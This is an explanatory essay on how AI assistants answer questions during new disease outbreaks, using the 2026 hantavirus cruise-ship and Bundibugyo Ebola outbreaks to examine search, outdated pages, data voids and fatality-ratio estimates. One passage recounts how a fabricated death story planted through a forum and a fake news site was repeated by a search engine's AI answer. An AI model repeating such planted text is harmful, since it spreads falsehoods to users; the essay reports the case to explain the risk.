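# How AI assistants should behave during a fast-moving outbreak of a new disease

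## New outbreaks, health authorities and AI assistants

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot built on a large language model, together with its search tools, instructions and filters. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known. When a new disease begins to spread, people ask assistants what it is, whether they are in danger and what to do, often before doctors and officials know the answers. Case counts, travel advice and even the name of the disease can change within a week, so a correct answer may soon be out of date.

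An outbreak is novel when nobody yet understands its cause, spread or severity well. The pathogen may be new to science, as the virus behind COVID-19 was in 2019, or it may be a familiar one behaving unexpectedly. This happened in 2026 with Andes hantavirus on a cruise ship in the Atlantic and with Bundibugyo virus, which causes a form of Ebola disease, in central Africa.

### What nobody knows in the first weeks

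An outbreak usually first appears as a cluster of sick people without a diagnosis. Laboratories look for the cause by testing samples for known pathogens and, if those tests fail, by sequencing the genetic material in the samples. On 5 May 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, in the Ituri province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The illness was killing a large share of the people who caught it, including health workers. The national laboratory in Kinshasa analysed 13 blood samples on 14 May and confirmed Bundibugyo virus in eight of them the next day, ten days after the alert, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). Laboratories found the cause of the cruise ship outbreak faster. According to WHO's *Hantavirus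 cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026), a South African laboratory found hantavirus in one critically ill passenger on the day WHO first heard of the cluster, and by 8 May further tests had identified the Andes species in WHO's six confirmed cases.

The route of spread takes longer to establish. Investigators reconstruct who met whom and when, compare virus genomes from different patients, and swab the places where people fell ill. Two months after the first report from the ship, WHO (2026) still could not say exactly how the virus had passed between passengers. Response teams had assumed it might spread by touch, by droplets landing on the face, or by inhaled particles. The pattern of cases did show that the virus was not spreading as measles does, because no contact off the ship caught it. Investigators had not determined where the first patients were infected, though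 WHO thought it likely happened on land before they boarded.

Quarantine rules depend on the incubation period, the time between infection and the first symptoms. To estimate it, researchers need patients with a known date of exposure, and there are few of these early in an outbreak. Contacts of the ship's patients had 42 days of follow-up. Twenty-one countries have since joined a study that tracks exposed people under a common protocol to measure incubation and immune response and to learn what makes some cases severe.

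The usual first measure of severity is the case fatality ratio, the number of deaths among identified cases divided by the number of identified cases. It can be very misleading while both numbers are still changing.

Knowledge about treatment tends to come last because it requires trials. Until then, doctors give supportive care, meaning help for failing lungs, heart and kidneys. This is still the only option for hantavirus, for which Outbreak Observatory (2026) lists no specific treatment or vaccine. For Bundibugyo, a trial of two therapies enrolled its first patient on 2 July, seven weeks after the laboratory in Kinshasa had identified the virus. UN News' *Taking the world's temperature* reported the enrolment and also that WHO had cleared the first molecular test for the virus for emergency use.

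### Who issues the advice

A health authority is a public body with a mandate to issue health advice. These authorities operate at different levels, and a person may hear from several of them on the same day.

WHO's main legal instrument is the International Health Regulations, a treaty that requires states to report events that could threaten other countries. Each state has a contact office for these reports, and the British office notified WHO of the sick passengers on 2 May. WHO then informs the public through Disease Outbreak News, a series of dated reports on its website. A typical report gives the case counts, describes the disease and the response, rates the risk and ends with advice. WHO publishes a new report when the situation has changed enough, which may take four days or a month, and the older ones stay online. A search can therefore return half a dozen official case counts for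 one outbreak, each correct on the day it was published.

The strongest alarm most people have heard of is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a formal declaration that an event needs a coordinated international response. WHO's Director-General makes it under Article 12 of the Regulations, after consulting the affected states, as WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* sets out. An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who then issues temporary recommendations that WHO cannot compel governments to follow. In the Ebola outbreak, WHO published its declaration on 17 May, but a later WHO report dates it to 16 May, so an assistant that looks up the date can find either one on an official page. WHO published the first set of recommendations on 22 May. The committee met again on 18 August, and WHO's *Second meeting of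 the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) contains the revised recommendations that followed.

A PHEIC does not mean that everyone in the world is in danger. On 22 May, when WHO had already declared the emergency, it rated the risk from the Ebola outbreak as very high in the DRC, high in the region and low globally.

Regional bodies work between WHO and individual states. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) serves the members of the African Union. On 5 June it launched a preparedness and response plan with WHO, asking for US$518 million. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) does similar work for the European Union. WHO also has regional offices, which publish guidance for their regions.

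National ministries hold most of the power. They declare outbreaks on their territory, run or oversee hospitals and laboratories, and set the rules that residents must obey. The health ministries of the DRC and Uganda declared the Ebola outbreak on 15 May, two days before the PHEIC, according to WHO's European office. Ministries also pass on international bodies' conclusions. Island.is' *Hantavirus infections linked to cruise ship* (2026), a notice on the Icelandic government's website, said on 8 May that WHO and the ECDC considered the risk to the general public low.

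### The two outbreaks of 2026

The MV Hondius, a Dutch-flagged cruise ship, was sailing from Argentina to Cabo Verde with 149 people from 23 countries aboard when passengers fell ill with a severe respiratory disease. Two had died by the time the United Kingdom notified WHO on 2 May. The cause was Andes virus, a hantavirus. People normally catch hantaviruses from the urine, droppings or saliva of infected rodents, but Andes virus is the only one known to pass from person to person, and it did so on the ship. As passengers went home or into hospital, health workers traced their contacts across 33 countries and territories, and more than 650 people completed quarantine or monitored themselves for symptoms. One late case, on the remote Atlantic island of Tristan da Cunha, was confirmed only after a sample reached a British laboratory. The last contact left quarantine on 2 July, and WHO declared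 the outbreak over the same day. Its final count was three deaths and 13 cases, 12 confirmed and one probable, all in people who had been aboard.

The Ebola outbreak has gone very differently. It is the DRC's seventeenth since 1976, according to WHO's *Ongoing outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), and it began in a single health zone in Ituri. By the end of July, WHO found, it had reached five provinces and passed the 2018–2020 outbreak as the largest the country had ever reported. Over the next four weeks, the number of affected health zones rose to 60, by WHO's count. Violence hampered the response. Around the start of July, attackers burned a treatment centre in Ituri, two people died and patients fled.

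Cases also appeared abroad. By 12 August WHO had recorded 20 in Uganda and one in France, and hospitals in Germany had treated patients too. Kenya's health ministry reported its first imported case on 6 October, in a traveller who came from the DRC through Uganda. Eight of the traveller's contacts later tested positive. Nigeria confirmed an imported case on 20 October. WHO nonetheless continued to advise against any restrictions on travel to or trade with the affected countries.

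WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the latest figures, which run to 2 December. The virus was still spreading in 44 of the 69 affected health zones, and health workers were reaching roughly 80% of the contacts they needed to follow each week, against a target of 95%. The Director-General upheld the PHEIC on 18 November.

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in the DRC | Deaths among them | Reported by |
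|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | 83 | 9 | WHO |
| 6 June | 515 | 91 | WHO |
| 30 July | 3,605 | 1,587 | WHO |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | WHO |
| 20 October | 9,704 | 4,687 | WHO |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | WHO |

The first row leaves out suspected cases, people with matching symptoms but no positive test. On 21 May the DRC had 746 of them, of whom 176 had died. Anyone who asked that day how many people had Ebola could have been told 83 or several hundred, depending on whether the answer included suspected cases.

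Both viruses were already known. Researchers had documented Andes virus passing between people in the 1990s, and Argentina had a substantial outbreak in 2018 and 2019. Bundibugyo virus had caused two earlier outbreaks, which killed between 30% and 50% of the people who caught it. The training data of a language model trained before May 2026 would therefore have included descriptions of both diseases, but not of these outbreaks. COVID-19 was caused by a pathogen with no such record, but it arrived almost three years before ChatGPT. Today's assistants have not yet been tested at scale by a truly new pathogen, so what people have learned from 2026 about how assistants behave comes from an easier case.

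### What an assistant is made of, and who asks it about health

An AI assistant has several parts, and an outbreak affects each differently. The central part is the trained model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text. Its training data contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. Further training shapes the model's manner, including how readily it hedges or refuses. Along with the user's question, the model receives written instructions from its developer or from a company that has built a product on it. Developers can rewrite these instructions in an afternoon, while retraining takes far longer. Retrieval, which means looking up documents while answering, usually by web search, is the part that can bring in this morning's case count. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen questions or answers and can block them or send them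 elsewhere, for instance when a question about a virus resembles a request for help with a weapon. Much of what users see depends on how these parts combine. OpenAI told reporters that its GPT-5 models had become more likely to search the web for recent research, ask follow-up questions, hedge and refer people to a professional, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026).

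More than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (23 July 2026). Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gave a figure of 230 million. The two announcements describe the questions slightly differently, which may account for some of the increase.

Independent surveys support the general picture, at least for the United States. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Both uses matter during an outbreak. Only 5% of those who use chatbots for health called the information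 unhelpful, but this measures satisfaction and is weak evidence of accuracy. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over. An earlier poll, KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), put use over the past year at 32%.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American volunteers had shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of them, more than any other of the 28 subjects, and its share peaked at around five and six in the morning, when few clinics are open. Volunteers who share their chat logs may not resemble other users. None of these studies separates questions about an outbreak from other health questions, and the surveys and chat logs are all American, while nearly all the Ebola patients are Congolese.

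### Four tensions

An assistant answers in seconds but a laboratory takes days, so a fast answer may be inaccurate. If somebody had asked on 10 May what was killing people in Mongbwalu, the accurate reply would have been that nobody knew yet. A confident guess would have sounded more useful, but false claims about an outbreak also start while people are waiting for laboratory results.

An AI assistant often does not know whether a user asking about an outbreak needs reassurance or a warning. In late May, it was correct to tell a reader in Oslo that the Ebola risk was low, but the same statement could have led to the death of a nurse in Ituri.

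Openness conflicts with preventing misuse because the same biological knowledge can help people stop a virus or make it worse. Both uses require understanding how the virus passes between people and what makes it more severe. An assistant that answers every such question may help cause a catastrophe, but refusing them all would deny help to the laboratories and hospitals working to protect people.

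Assistants also have to weigh deference to health authorities against independent judgment. These authorities usually know more about an outbreak than anybody else, but they disagree with one another and sometimes reverse themselves, as several did over masks during COVID-19. An assistant that only repeats official advice will repeat the authorities' mistakes to millions of people. But an assistant that trusts its own reading of the evidence over WHO's or a health ministry's needs a good reason to think it is right and they are wrong.

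## How an assistant learns about an event newer than its training

If an outbreak begins after a model's training cutoff, the model can learn about it only from text supplied with the question, which in practice means web search results.

Developers publish the training cutoff as a single date, but a model's knowledge becomes sparser as that date approaches. People go on writing about an event for months, so the training data usually contains less about the last weeks before the cutoff than about the year before. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests where a model's knowledge actually ends. It uses 1,713 questions, drawn from about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke, and looks for the dates at which the model's accuracy drops.

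A model without search may still answer questions about events after its training cutoff. If someone had asked one in June 2026 about Ebola in Ituri, it could have given a fluent account of the 2018–2020 outbreak, which also reached that province.

When an assistant has a search tool, the system decides whether to search, and the model writes one or more queries. A search engine ranks pages and returns text from some of them. The model then uses that text and what it learned in training to write an answer, usually with links. Each step can go wrong, and the user sees only the finished answer.

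### Deciding whether to search

"Is there Ebola in Uganda?" is plainly about current events, but many questions whose answers depend on an outbreak don't mention it. Someone who asks for an itinerary for Uganda, or about a fever after coming home from there, may not know that Ebola has spread to the country.

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, measured how often assistants miss a change that the user has not mentioned. They listed deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, all after the training cutoffs of the eight models they tested, and wrote a direct and an indirect question for each. For the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March, the direct question was whether he is alive, and the indirect one was which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword for a new book. The researchers kept an indirect question only if the model,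 with search switched off, recommended the dead person all three times it was asked. If the model then left that person out when it could search, it had probably found the news.

The models almost always found the change when they were asked about it directly and set to reason at length. On indirect questions about deaths, their accuracy was lower by a median of 27.5 percentage points with the developers' own search tools, and by 40.5 points when the models reasoned only briefly. In 13 of 15 test configurations, at least three quarters of the failures on these questions happened because the model did not search or searched only for something else. Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning briefly, ran no search for 68% of these questions. It answered nearly 80% correctly when it ran two or more searches.

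The gap was smaller for people who had left office, at 15 points with long reasoning. Phukan and colleagues suspect that models check on officeholders more readily because officeholders change often. If so, models would check less readily for outbreaks, which are rare in any given place, even though an outbreak changes the right answer to many ordinary questions about that place. This is an extrapolation, since none of the test questions concerned health.

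The researchers expect that instructing the model to verify every fact behind its answer would help but require a lot of work, because an answer rests on many unstated assumptions and each replacement for a failed suggestion needs checking too. The model also can't check assumptions it doesn't think of. In their example, a safari reserve is open, but a drought has driven the animals away. Listing everything that might spoil the trip is much harder than recognizing that a known drought could.

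### Finding the right page

Once the system does search, most errors come from what the search returns. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on 14 consecutive days in February 2026. Each day they generated multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News articles in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They gave every chatbot all 2,100 questions with search switched on and sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 39% of them, the search had returned nothing useful. In another 33%, it had returned a page on the right topic with different details, and the model had answered from that page. For example, one question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave the figure as 7%, but the chatbots found English pages that gave 10–12%.

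An outbreak produces many outdated official pages that look like current ones. In early June 2026, Africa CDC had confirmed 397 Ebola cases and 63 deaths, a fatality rate of around 16%, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO and Africa CDC launch joint Ebola response plan*. About 250 bodies had yet to be tested. An assistant that treated this report as current in December would have given a fatality rate of 16%, when almost half of the confirmed patients had died by then.

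Accuracy also varies with the language of the question. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79% against 89–91% in the other five languages. The models wrote and reasoned well in Hindi, but when they answered Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap arose because the BBC's Hindi service covers more local news, which is harder to find in any language. Accuracy in French was nearly as high as in English, which is encouraging for the DRC, where French is the official language. Suzgun and colleagues did not test Swahili, which is widely spoken in the east of the country.

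A search can also return good advice for the wrong country. Search engines adjust their results to the user's location. All the queries in this study came from servers in the United States, which may have caused the Hindi questions to return more English pages. A nurse in Kampala who asks in English about protective equipment could receive American or British rules that depend on supplies the hospital does not have. The study did not measure how often this happens with health advice.

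### Data voids

A data void is a search topic on which little reliable material exists yet. Search engines return the best matches they have, even when those are poor, so unreliable sources rank high.

New outbreaks create data voids because people start searching before anyone can publish a reliable answer. Until a laboratory identified the illness in Mongbwalu, any page naming its cause would have been a guess. Once the laboratory had named Bundibugyo virus, a search for that name would have matched years of accurate pages about the two earlier outbreaks and very few about the new one. Suzgun and colleagues found a similar weakness in searches for ordinary news, which failed most often on very local details, such as incidents in a single village. They chose the BBC partly because search engines index it well, so less prominent outlets would probably be harder to find.

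An incident in June 2026 shows how an assistant can go wrong when there is little reliable information to find. Search Assist, which shows AI answers above the search engine DuckDuckGo's results, stated that US President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. Members of a Reddit forum had invented the story, and a site called WKNA49 had published it as news. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) notes that the answer cited this article next to an unrelated ABC News report. *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), from the AI incident register of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, attributes the error partly to hallucination, although the model had not made the story up. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and corrected the result.

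Reputable outlets had little reason to write about a rabies death that had not happened, so a search for one could easily turn up the false article first. DuckDuckGo says Search Assist links to only one or two sources per answer, which leaves little chance for a second page to contradict the first. The pranksters planted this story, but an honest mistake about a new disease could also turn up first if little else had been written about it.

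### Combining pages with memory, and citing them

A model can answer from its training data even when the right page is in its context. Suzgun and colleagues attributed 8% of all errors to this, and 21% of those made by Gemini 3 Pro. In an outbreak, the model may give facts about a better-known relative of the virus instead. Most writing about hantaviruses concerns species that do not spread between people. A model that relied on it could have told a passenger on the MV Hondius that a sick cabin-mate posed no risk, even though WHO's page on Andes virus contradicted this.

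Models also make some errors while reading. Dropping a qualifier, such as reporting a "proposed" measure as enacted, accounted for only 1.5% of errors, and confusing the date of an event with the date of the article for only 1.8%. The researchers think that confusion over time also caused many of the wrong-page errors, though. During an outbreak, dropping the word "suspected" or "confirmed" can change a case count ninefold, as it would have with the Congolese figures of 21 May.

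Links give less assurance about an answer's accuracy than they seem to. Across six chatbots, Suzgun and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between citing sources and being right. GPT-5 cited at least one source in 98% of its answers but came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and came third. Readers can catch a bad citation by opening it, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

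### Accuracy on fresh news

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31%, and 20% contained major inaccuracies, some of them outdated information (AIB, *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*). Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The results were better than in an earlier BBC study, but the EBU cautioned that the two sets are not directly comparable.

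These figures are now old. The EBU was still using them in July 2026 to argue for regulation, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and by then 10% of respondents to a large international survey were using chatbots for news. The February 2026 results of Suzgun and colleagues look much better:

| Chatbot | Correct answers | False premises flagged | Correct answers when the question had a false premise |
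|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | about 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

Part of the improvement is real, since the best search-equipped systems scored roughly 60% on a comparable test in 2022. But choosing among five options is easier than writing an answer that a journalist will grade for sourcing and context. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options for one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. Search accounted for much of the success, since accuracy on the American and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 points without it.

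The last two columns of the table come from a smaller test, with 100 English questions per model, each containing one subtle error, such as a real statistic credited to the wrong organisation. Frightened people who half-remember a headline ask questions like these. A model may accept the error and look for pages that fit it. The researchers regard the steep drop as only suggestive, because they made all the errors by one method, from four days of news, and other kinds of error might give different results.

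Other tests from 2026 used claims that were already circulating. In January, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put ten false claims to 11 chatbots, which repeated them more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an August test in which NewsGuard and the American broadcaster used 30 questions built from false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked these stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Those summaries matter in an outbreak because people see them without choosing to consult an assistant. The two tests used different claims, so they do not show that chatbots improved between January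 and August.

Researchers at Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on politics, health care and other news. They found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

AI companies object to some of these methods. When the British fact-checkers at Full Fact published a critical test, OpenAI replied that Full Fact had used the channel meant for software developers, which does not reproduce what ordinary ChatGPT users get. Google said that the Gemini models in the test were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims. OpenAI's objection applies in part to Suzgun and colleagues, who also used developer channels, but with each company's own search switched on.

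A larger gap for outbreaks is that test designers avoid facts that change, because they need answers that stay correct. The rules for *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test of web search on recent news, exclude facts that are likely to change, such as the number of victims in an event. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it leaves out the question people ask every day in an outbreak, which is how many have fallen ill or died.

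### Searching only official sources

An assistant can avoid poor pages by searching only trusted sources. *ARIES* (Wattamwar and Akwafuo, 2026) describes a system that does this to monitor outbreaks. A user types a question, and a "manager" model divides it among three others. The first searches PubMed, an index of medical research; the second queries CDC WONDER, a database of American health statistics run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention; and the third retrieves WHO's Disease Outbreak News. The manager checks the results for contradictions, such as a WHO rating of low risk alongside a spike in American deaths, and writes a briefing with a list of sources.

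The published test of ARIES is too thin to support Wattamwar and Akwafuo's claim that such a system can outperform general models. They ran one question, about the spread of a strain of mpox, through four combinations of OpenAI models, and reported the length of each briefing and its number of sources. The shortest had 323 words and three sources, and the longest had 2,962 words and 20 sources. They preferred the longest, but did not report checking any briefing for accuracy or comparing ARIES with an ordinary assistant. The shortest briefing described emerging community transmission and a moderate risk, while the longest reported only limited documentation of sustained transmission. The shortest also had placeholders in its source list where the links should have been.

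*An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (Consoli, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more modest system at the European Commission's research centre, which takes in new Disease Outbreak News reports every day. Three open models each extract the disease, country, date, number of cases and number of deaths, and the system keeps the majority answer. If two models extract 15 cases and one extracts 17, it records 15. An assistant could query the resulting public dataset for a count without having to interpret prose. But each record has only one field for cases, so it can't hold both of WHO's figures for 21 May, 83 confirmed cases and 746 suspected.

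Restricting the search also makes an assistant as slow as its sources. Between 30 July and 26 August, confirmed Ebola cases in the DRC rose by about 80 a day, so an official page a week old would have been missing more than 500 cases. The delay matters most at the start, when there may be no official page. The assistant also misses information published only by sources it doesn't search. ARIES does not search Africa CDC or the Congolese and Ugandan health ministries, though the ministries declared the Ebola outbreak before WHO declared an international emergency.

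### Feeds from health authorities

A direct feed would avoid some of these problems. A health authority would send its current figures and advice to the assistant in a fixed format, so the model would not have to find the right page. The closest thing a major developer has announced is a plugin, described in OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), that gives ChatGPT structured access to nine official health databases. The five that OpenAI names cover clinical trials, research papers, drug names, drug labels and American insurance coverage, and none tracks outbreaks. The plugin is for healthcare organisations and eligible American clinicians, not the general public.

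OpenAI has also promised to work with public-health agencies. Its June 2026 plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, offers vetted institutions access to its biology models and support for early-warning systems that experts would use. The plan does not mention sending outbreak information to the public version of ChatGPT. It is unclear whether any developer has a separate arrangement with WHO, the American CDC or another authority to send such information to its public assistant.

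Some authorities are building their own assistants. In March 2026, WHO's regional office for Africa announced an early-warning platform with a chatbot that lets health officials ask about its data in plain language, according to Semafor. ITWeb Africa's *Africa CDC to launch AI platform for info sharing* reports that Africa CDC plans a portal for its member states with search, translation and a chatbot, and that pilots have begun in some countries. Because WHO's chatbot is for officials and Africa CDC designed its portal mainly for governments, most people with a question about an outbreak will still depend on what a general assistant finds on the web.

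## Stating what is known, what is unknown and what may change

Searching helps an assistant only with published facts. During an outbreak, people also ask questions that nobody can answer yet or that experts disagree on.

### Deep uncertainty

An assistant that does not know how many Ebola cases WHO has confirmed can find out with one more search. Other questions only require waiting for results, as with the illness in Mongbwalu, which laboratories had an agreed way to identify. A search does not remove deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the right model of a problem or on the probabilities of its outcomes. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND Corporation study of long-term policy, also used the term for disputes about how much each outcome matters.

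The eventual size of the Ebola outbreak is a good example of an unknown. Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, fitted growth curves to the Congolese government's counts from 14 May to 14 July and extended them to January 2027. A logistic curve, which levels off as quickly as it rises, gave about 2,435 cases. A Gompertz curve, which levels off more slowly, gave 3,508. Continuing the recent average of 47.6 cases a day gave 10,839. When the researchers loosened a constraint on a more flexible curve, it fitted the data better and gave more than 24,000. They concluded that the data could not identify the final size.

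The case count passed 3,508 before the end of July, partly because officials added older cases to the records on 22 July. By 2 December it was 12,550, above all three scenarios. Mwenebitu and colleagues had offered the scenarios for planning and warned against reading them as predictions. They gave a statistical range of 2,182 to 2,722 around the logistic model's figure, but it covers only the error within that model. The models' figures differed by far more than that range. When the paper came out in October, two of its three scenarios were already obsolete, and an assistant that found it then could easily have quoted one of them as a forecast.

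### How deadly is Bundibugyo Ebola?

Even the current fatality rate of an outbreak can be hard to establish. At the end of May 2026, news reports put the rate for the new outbreak at around 10%. On 1 June, Geddes (2026) warned in *Just how deadly is Ebola?*, an explainer for the vaccine alliance Gavi, that such early figures can be too high or too low.

The crude case fatality ratio (CFR) is the number of deaths so far divided by the number of cases so far. For the DRC, WHO counts only confirmed cases and the deaths among them. Mwenebitu and colleagues define a confirmed case as anyone with a positive genetic test from the national reference laboratory or one of its mobile units. The count includes many people who died outside Ebola treatment centres. WHO's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), a weekly report with data to 23 August, classes deaths at home or in other health facilities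 as "community deaths". These made up 171 of that week's 302 confirmed deaths. The report also includes probable cases when it calculates the CFR, which raises Uganda's ratio from 10% to 14.3% but makes no difference for the DRC, where it lists no probable cases.

| Date in 2026 | Deaths / confirmed cases in the DRC | Crude CFR | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 4 / 8 | 50% | Mwenebitu and colleagues |
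| 29 May | 42 / 263 | 16.0% | Mwenebitu and colleagues |
| 6 June | 91 / 515 | 17.7% | WHO |
| 17 June | 232 / 896 | 25.9% | WHO |
| 1 July | 452 / 1,460 | 31.0% | WHO |
| 15 July | 828 / 2,124 | 39.0% | WHO |
| 12 August | 2,184 / 4,665 | 46.8% | WHO |
| 26 August | 2,786 / 5,794 | 48.1% | WHO |
| 20 October | 4,687 / 9,704 | 48.3% | WHO |
| 2 December | 6,209 / 12,550 | 49.5% | WHO |

The ratios in the first and last rows are similar only by chance. With eight cases, one more or one fewer death changes the ratio by more than 12 percentage points. A few days later, with 51 cases and still four deaths, the ratio had dropped to 7.8%.

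Much of the rise after that comes from the delay between falling ill and dying. In early June confirmed cases were doubling about every eight days, so roughly half of them had been confirmed in the past eight days. In earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks, patients who died typically did so 9 to 11 days after their first symptoms. Many of the patients who would later die were therefore still alive on 6 June and counted only as cases.

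Testing can distort the fatality ratio in either direction. The disease looks deadlier than it is if mild cases go untested, and milder if people die without being tested. When Africa CDC's figures gave a ratio of 16% in early June, about 250 bodies had yet to be tested. If half of them had been positive, the ratio would have been 36%. The ratio among health workers also suggests that detection or care matters a great deal. According to WHO, 45 of 155 infected health workers (29%) had died by 9 August, when the ratio for all patients was close to 47%. Health workers probably get tests and treatment sooner than other people, but their ratio may also be lower because none of them are small children, who die of the disease more often.

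### Correcting for the delay

The standard correction comes from Nishiura and colleagues' *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2009). It leaves the number of deaths alone and shrinks the number of cases:

adjusted CFR on day t = D(t) ÷ Σ [c(j) × F(t − j)]

D(t) is the number of deaths up to day t, c(j) is the number of new cases on day j, and F(s) is the share of eventual deaths that happen within s days of falling ill. The sum runs over all days so far. Yesterday's cases add almost nothing to it, while cases from two months ago count in full. Researchers can take F from past outbreaks or from a group of hospital patients, according to *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time* (2022).

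If an outbreak is growing at a steady daily rate r, and the time from illness to death follows an exponential distribution with a mean of T days, the crude CFR equals the true CFR multiplied by 1/(1 + rT). Nishiura and colleagues tried their method on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong. Using only data up to 27 March, they estimated a CFR of 18.1% (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 28.1%). The CFR at the end of the outbreak was 17.2% (302 deaths among 1,755 cases).

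In the first week of June 2026, the Congolese count was growing at a rate of about 0.09 a day. With T at 10 days, the factor is 1/1.9, and dividing the crude 17.7% by it gives about 34%. This figure is rough because the formula measures time from the first symptoms, whereas the Congolese reports counted cases when a laboratory later confirmed them. The true correction for delay was therefore probably smaller. Laboratories were also working through a backlog of old samples, which made the outbreak seem to grow faster than it did. Even so, 34% would have been a much better guide to the following months than 17.7%.

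A crude way to correct the case fatality rate for the delay between case reports and deaths is to divide recent deaths by the cases reported a fixed number of days earlier. In simulations for *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026), this lagged ratio spiked to 2.5% when the true rate was 1%, while a ratio that used the full distribution of delays stayed close to the true rate. An assistant that improvises a correction could therefore produce a worse estimate than the one it started with.

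A confidence interval does not solve the problem either. Mwenebitu and colleagues gave an interval of 36.3% to 40.5% for the 14 July ratio, but six weeks later the ratio was 48.1%. They explained that such intervals reflect only the number of cases and do not account for delay or missed infections.

By late August the number of new cases had roughly levelled off, so delay mattered less, but who got tested could still skew the ratio. WHO noted that local surveillance may find fatal infections more reliably than mild ones. If so, the latest figure of 49.5% overstates an infected person's risk of dying. But about 2,800 of the confirmed patients had neither died nor recovered in the records of 2 December, and some of them will die. The ratio's direction is therefore much less clear in December than it was in June, when there were good grounds for expecting it to rise.

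### Two answers to the same question

Suppose someone had asked an assistant on 8 June how deadly Bundibugyo Ebola was. In WHO's counts, 17.7% of the people who had tested positive had died by then. It would have been misleading to reply that the disease kills 17.7% of the people who catch it, because the figure covered only people with a positive test and could change as the outbreak went on.

A better reply would have been that 91 of the 515 people who tested positive had died by 6 June, or about 18%, and that this share would probably rise, because many of the others had only just fallen ill and earlier outbreaks of the same virus had killed 30% to 50% of patients. It could have added that nobody knew how many mild cases or deaths at home had gone uncounted. All of this was still true on 26 August, by which time the short answer was too low by a factor of nearly three.

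The earlier outbreaks are a useful check on a surprising early figure, but they were small and researchers disagree about them too. Geddes gives their CFRs as 32% and 36%, whereas WHO gives 30% and 50%, probably because they count different cases in the 2012 outbreak. *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007* (de Padua and Akhmetzhanov, 2026) reanalyses the 2007 outbreak and estimates a CFR of 31%, or 25% after allowing for an estimated 15% of cases that surveillance missed.

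New data soon supported the expectation of a rise. WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), with data to 14 June, shows that confirmed deaths had grown by 90% in a week and confirmed cases by at most 60%, which raised the ratio of deaths to cases.

### Principles of outbreak risk communication

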